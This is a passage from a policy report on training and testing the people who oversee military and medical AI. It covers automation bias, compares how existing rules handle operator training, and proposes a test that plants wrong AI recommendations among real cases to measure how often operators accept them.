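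Under the original timetable, these high-risk rules were to apply to most listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. It also proposed changing Article 4 to require the Commission and national governments to encourage AI literacy. If the dates moved as proposed, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone in December 2026. Employers need to check the amended Act, because the 2024 text may no longer describe their duties.

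### Attendance and performance

| Rule | Who needs training | In what | Must anyone measure how people handle wrong and right advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration | People who use military AI or approve its use | Capabilities, limitations and automation bias | No |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Operators and their chain of command | How the weapon works and its likely effects | No, though states must test the weapon |
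| Directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders | Capabilities, limitations, doctrine and procedures | Not explicitly, though some weapons need a demonstration |
| NSPM-11 | Relevant national security personnel | Using AI under official guidance, and its capabilities and limitations | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 4 (2024 wording) | Staff and others who operate AI for an organisation | AI literacy suited to the setting | No |
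| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (2024 wording) | People who oversee high-risk systems | Enough to oversee the system competently | No |

An organisation can comply with most of these rules by recording who attended a course. That record is weak evidence of how well attendees judge when to rely on automated advice. Wrong advice still misled physicians in Pakistan who had received AI training, and nobody knows whether courses explain the West Point cadets' better results.

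None of these rules mentions algorithm aversion. The Political Declaration, the UN draft and Article 14 warn only against relying on AI too much, so a course that made people reject good and bad advice alike would seem to satisfy them. Such a course could endanger an air defence crew by leading them to ignore a correct missile warning. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses the problem, because it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets.

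### Arguments for and against training duties

Training is cheap compared with redesigning a weapon or doubling the number of reviewers, and an armed force can change a lesson faster than it can change most equipment. If engineers discover that an algorithm misidentifies partly hidden aircraft, instructors can tell crews the same day. Other safeguards also depend on training. An override button doesn't help if the operator doesn't know when to press it, and a missing warning can mislead users who don't know what the software checks for.

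These are good reasons to require training, but they don't show that a typical course works. Even a cheap course may not be worth taking if the organisation concludes from it that it no longer needs a second reviewer.

Critics worry that such duties shift responsibility to the operator. After a mistaken strike, a commander could use a training certificate to argue that the operator had learned about automation bias and should have known better, even if the commander had set a quota that left less than a minute to check each target. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes AI's brittleness and opacity as "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military has fielded a system.

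The rules put only part of the burden on operators. Directive 3000.09 also requires understandable displays and tested systems, and the UN draft makes states as well as individuals responsible for their decisions. But it will usually be easier to blame the operator, because a training certificate identifies one person, while responsibility for a confusing display or an impossible workload is spread across many people and several years.

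Measuring operators' performance would make it harder for an organisation to blame an individual operator for an error. Suppose a test shows that 40% of certified operators accept a certain kind of wrong recommendation when they have 30 seconds to review it. If an operator later makes this mistake in the field, the organisation can hardly call it unforeseeable or attribute it to one person's carelessness. An organisation may prefer not to have that evidence, which is a reason for an outside body to require it.

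### A test with planted advice

Some airport X-ray machines insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags, then show whether the screener noticed them. An armed force or a hospital regulator could partly copy this method, using past cases whose right answers are known. These tests should use exercises or archived files, because a planted target in a live operation could lead to a real strike.

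Each operator might review 60 cases on the display they normally use, at the speed and workload they normally face:

- 30 in which the system gives right advice
- 10 in which it gives wrong advice
- 10 in which it fails to flag a real problem
- 10 in which it is silent because nothing is wrong

At four minutes per case, this would take half a working day. The wrong advice should come from the system's own failures where possible, since invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The proposed incident repository would be one source of real failures. Another could be the "model card" listing a system's known failure modes, which ARI wants AI suppliers to complete before they win a contract.

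Some equally trained colleagues should review the same cases without the system's advice. If they make almost as many errors as the operators who saw the advice, on the cases where it was wrong, those cases are simply hard, and a course on automation bias would probably not help much.

The organisation should then report how often operators followed wrong advice, rejected right advice and missed problems that the system had not flagged. If 20 operators gave 200 responses to wrong advice and followed it in 40 of them, the true rate would probably lie between about 15% and 26%. The range might be slightly wider because one person's answers tend to be similar. A single operator who followed two of ten wrong recommendations could have a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The test is therefore reasonable for judging a unit and its training, but too imprecise for deciding which individuals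 to dismiss.

A second test after six months, with new cases, would show whether ordinary use had changed people's habits. The next table gives invented results for one unit.

| | After training | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 20% | 35% |
| Right advice rejected | 15% | 8% |
| Unflagged problems missed | 30% | 45% |

These operators have become more willing to accept the system's advice, right or wrong. But they can still tell right advice from wrong about as well as before (d′ was about 1.9 in the first test and 1.8 in the second). Practice with the system's failures might restore their caution. If they had instead followed more wrong advice and rejected more right advice, the organisation would need to check for fading skills, a heavier workload or a change in the software.

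Software changes are the hardest part to manage. Wood and Hamilton point out that militaries have good reasons to retrain AI on new battlefield data, but that small changes in the data can alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, and that testing one version can take longer than building the next. A unit's test results could therefore be out of date within weeks. Retesting a few operators after each major update would be more practical than recertifying everyone, though it would detect only large changes.

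Another weakness of the test is that operators will probably do better on it than in their everyday work, especially with a system that rarely fails. A quarter of the test's recommendations are wrong, and operators who know they are being tested will look for mistakes. Adding more cases would not fix this. Spreading the planted cases over several weeks of routine exercises would help, but the organisation would wait longer for results.

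Armed forces have a legitimate reason to keep the results secret, since an enemy who knew which errors crews miss could try to cause them. They could still report the results to a legislative committee or an independent testing office. In the United States, the natural choice would be the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which already oversees realistic testing of weapons. The Senate draft would give that office more work on autonomous systems, but the Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.
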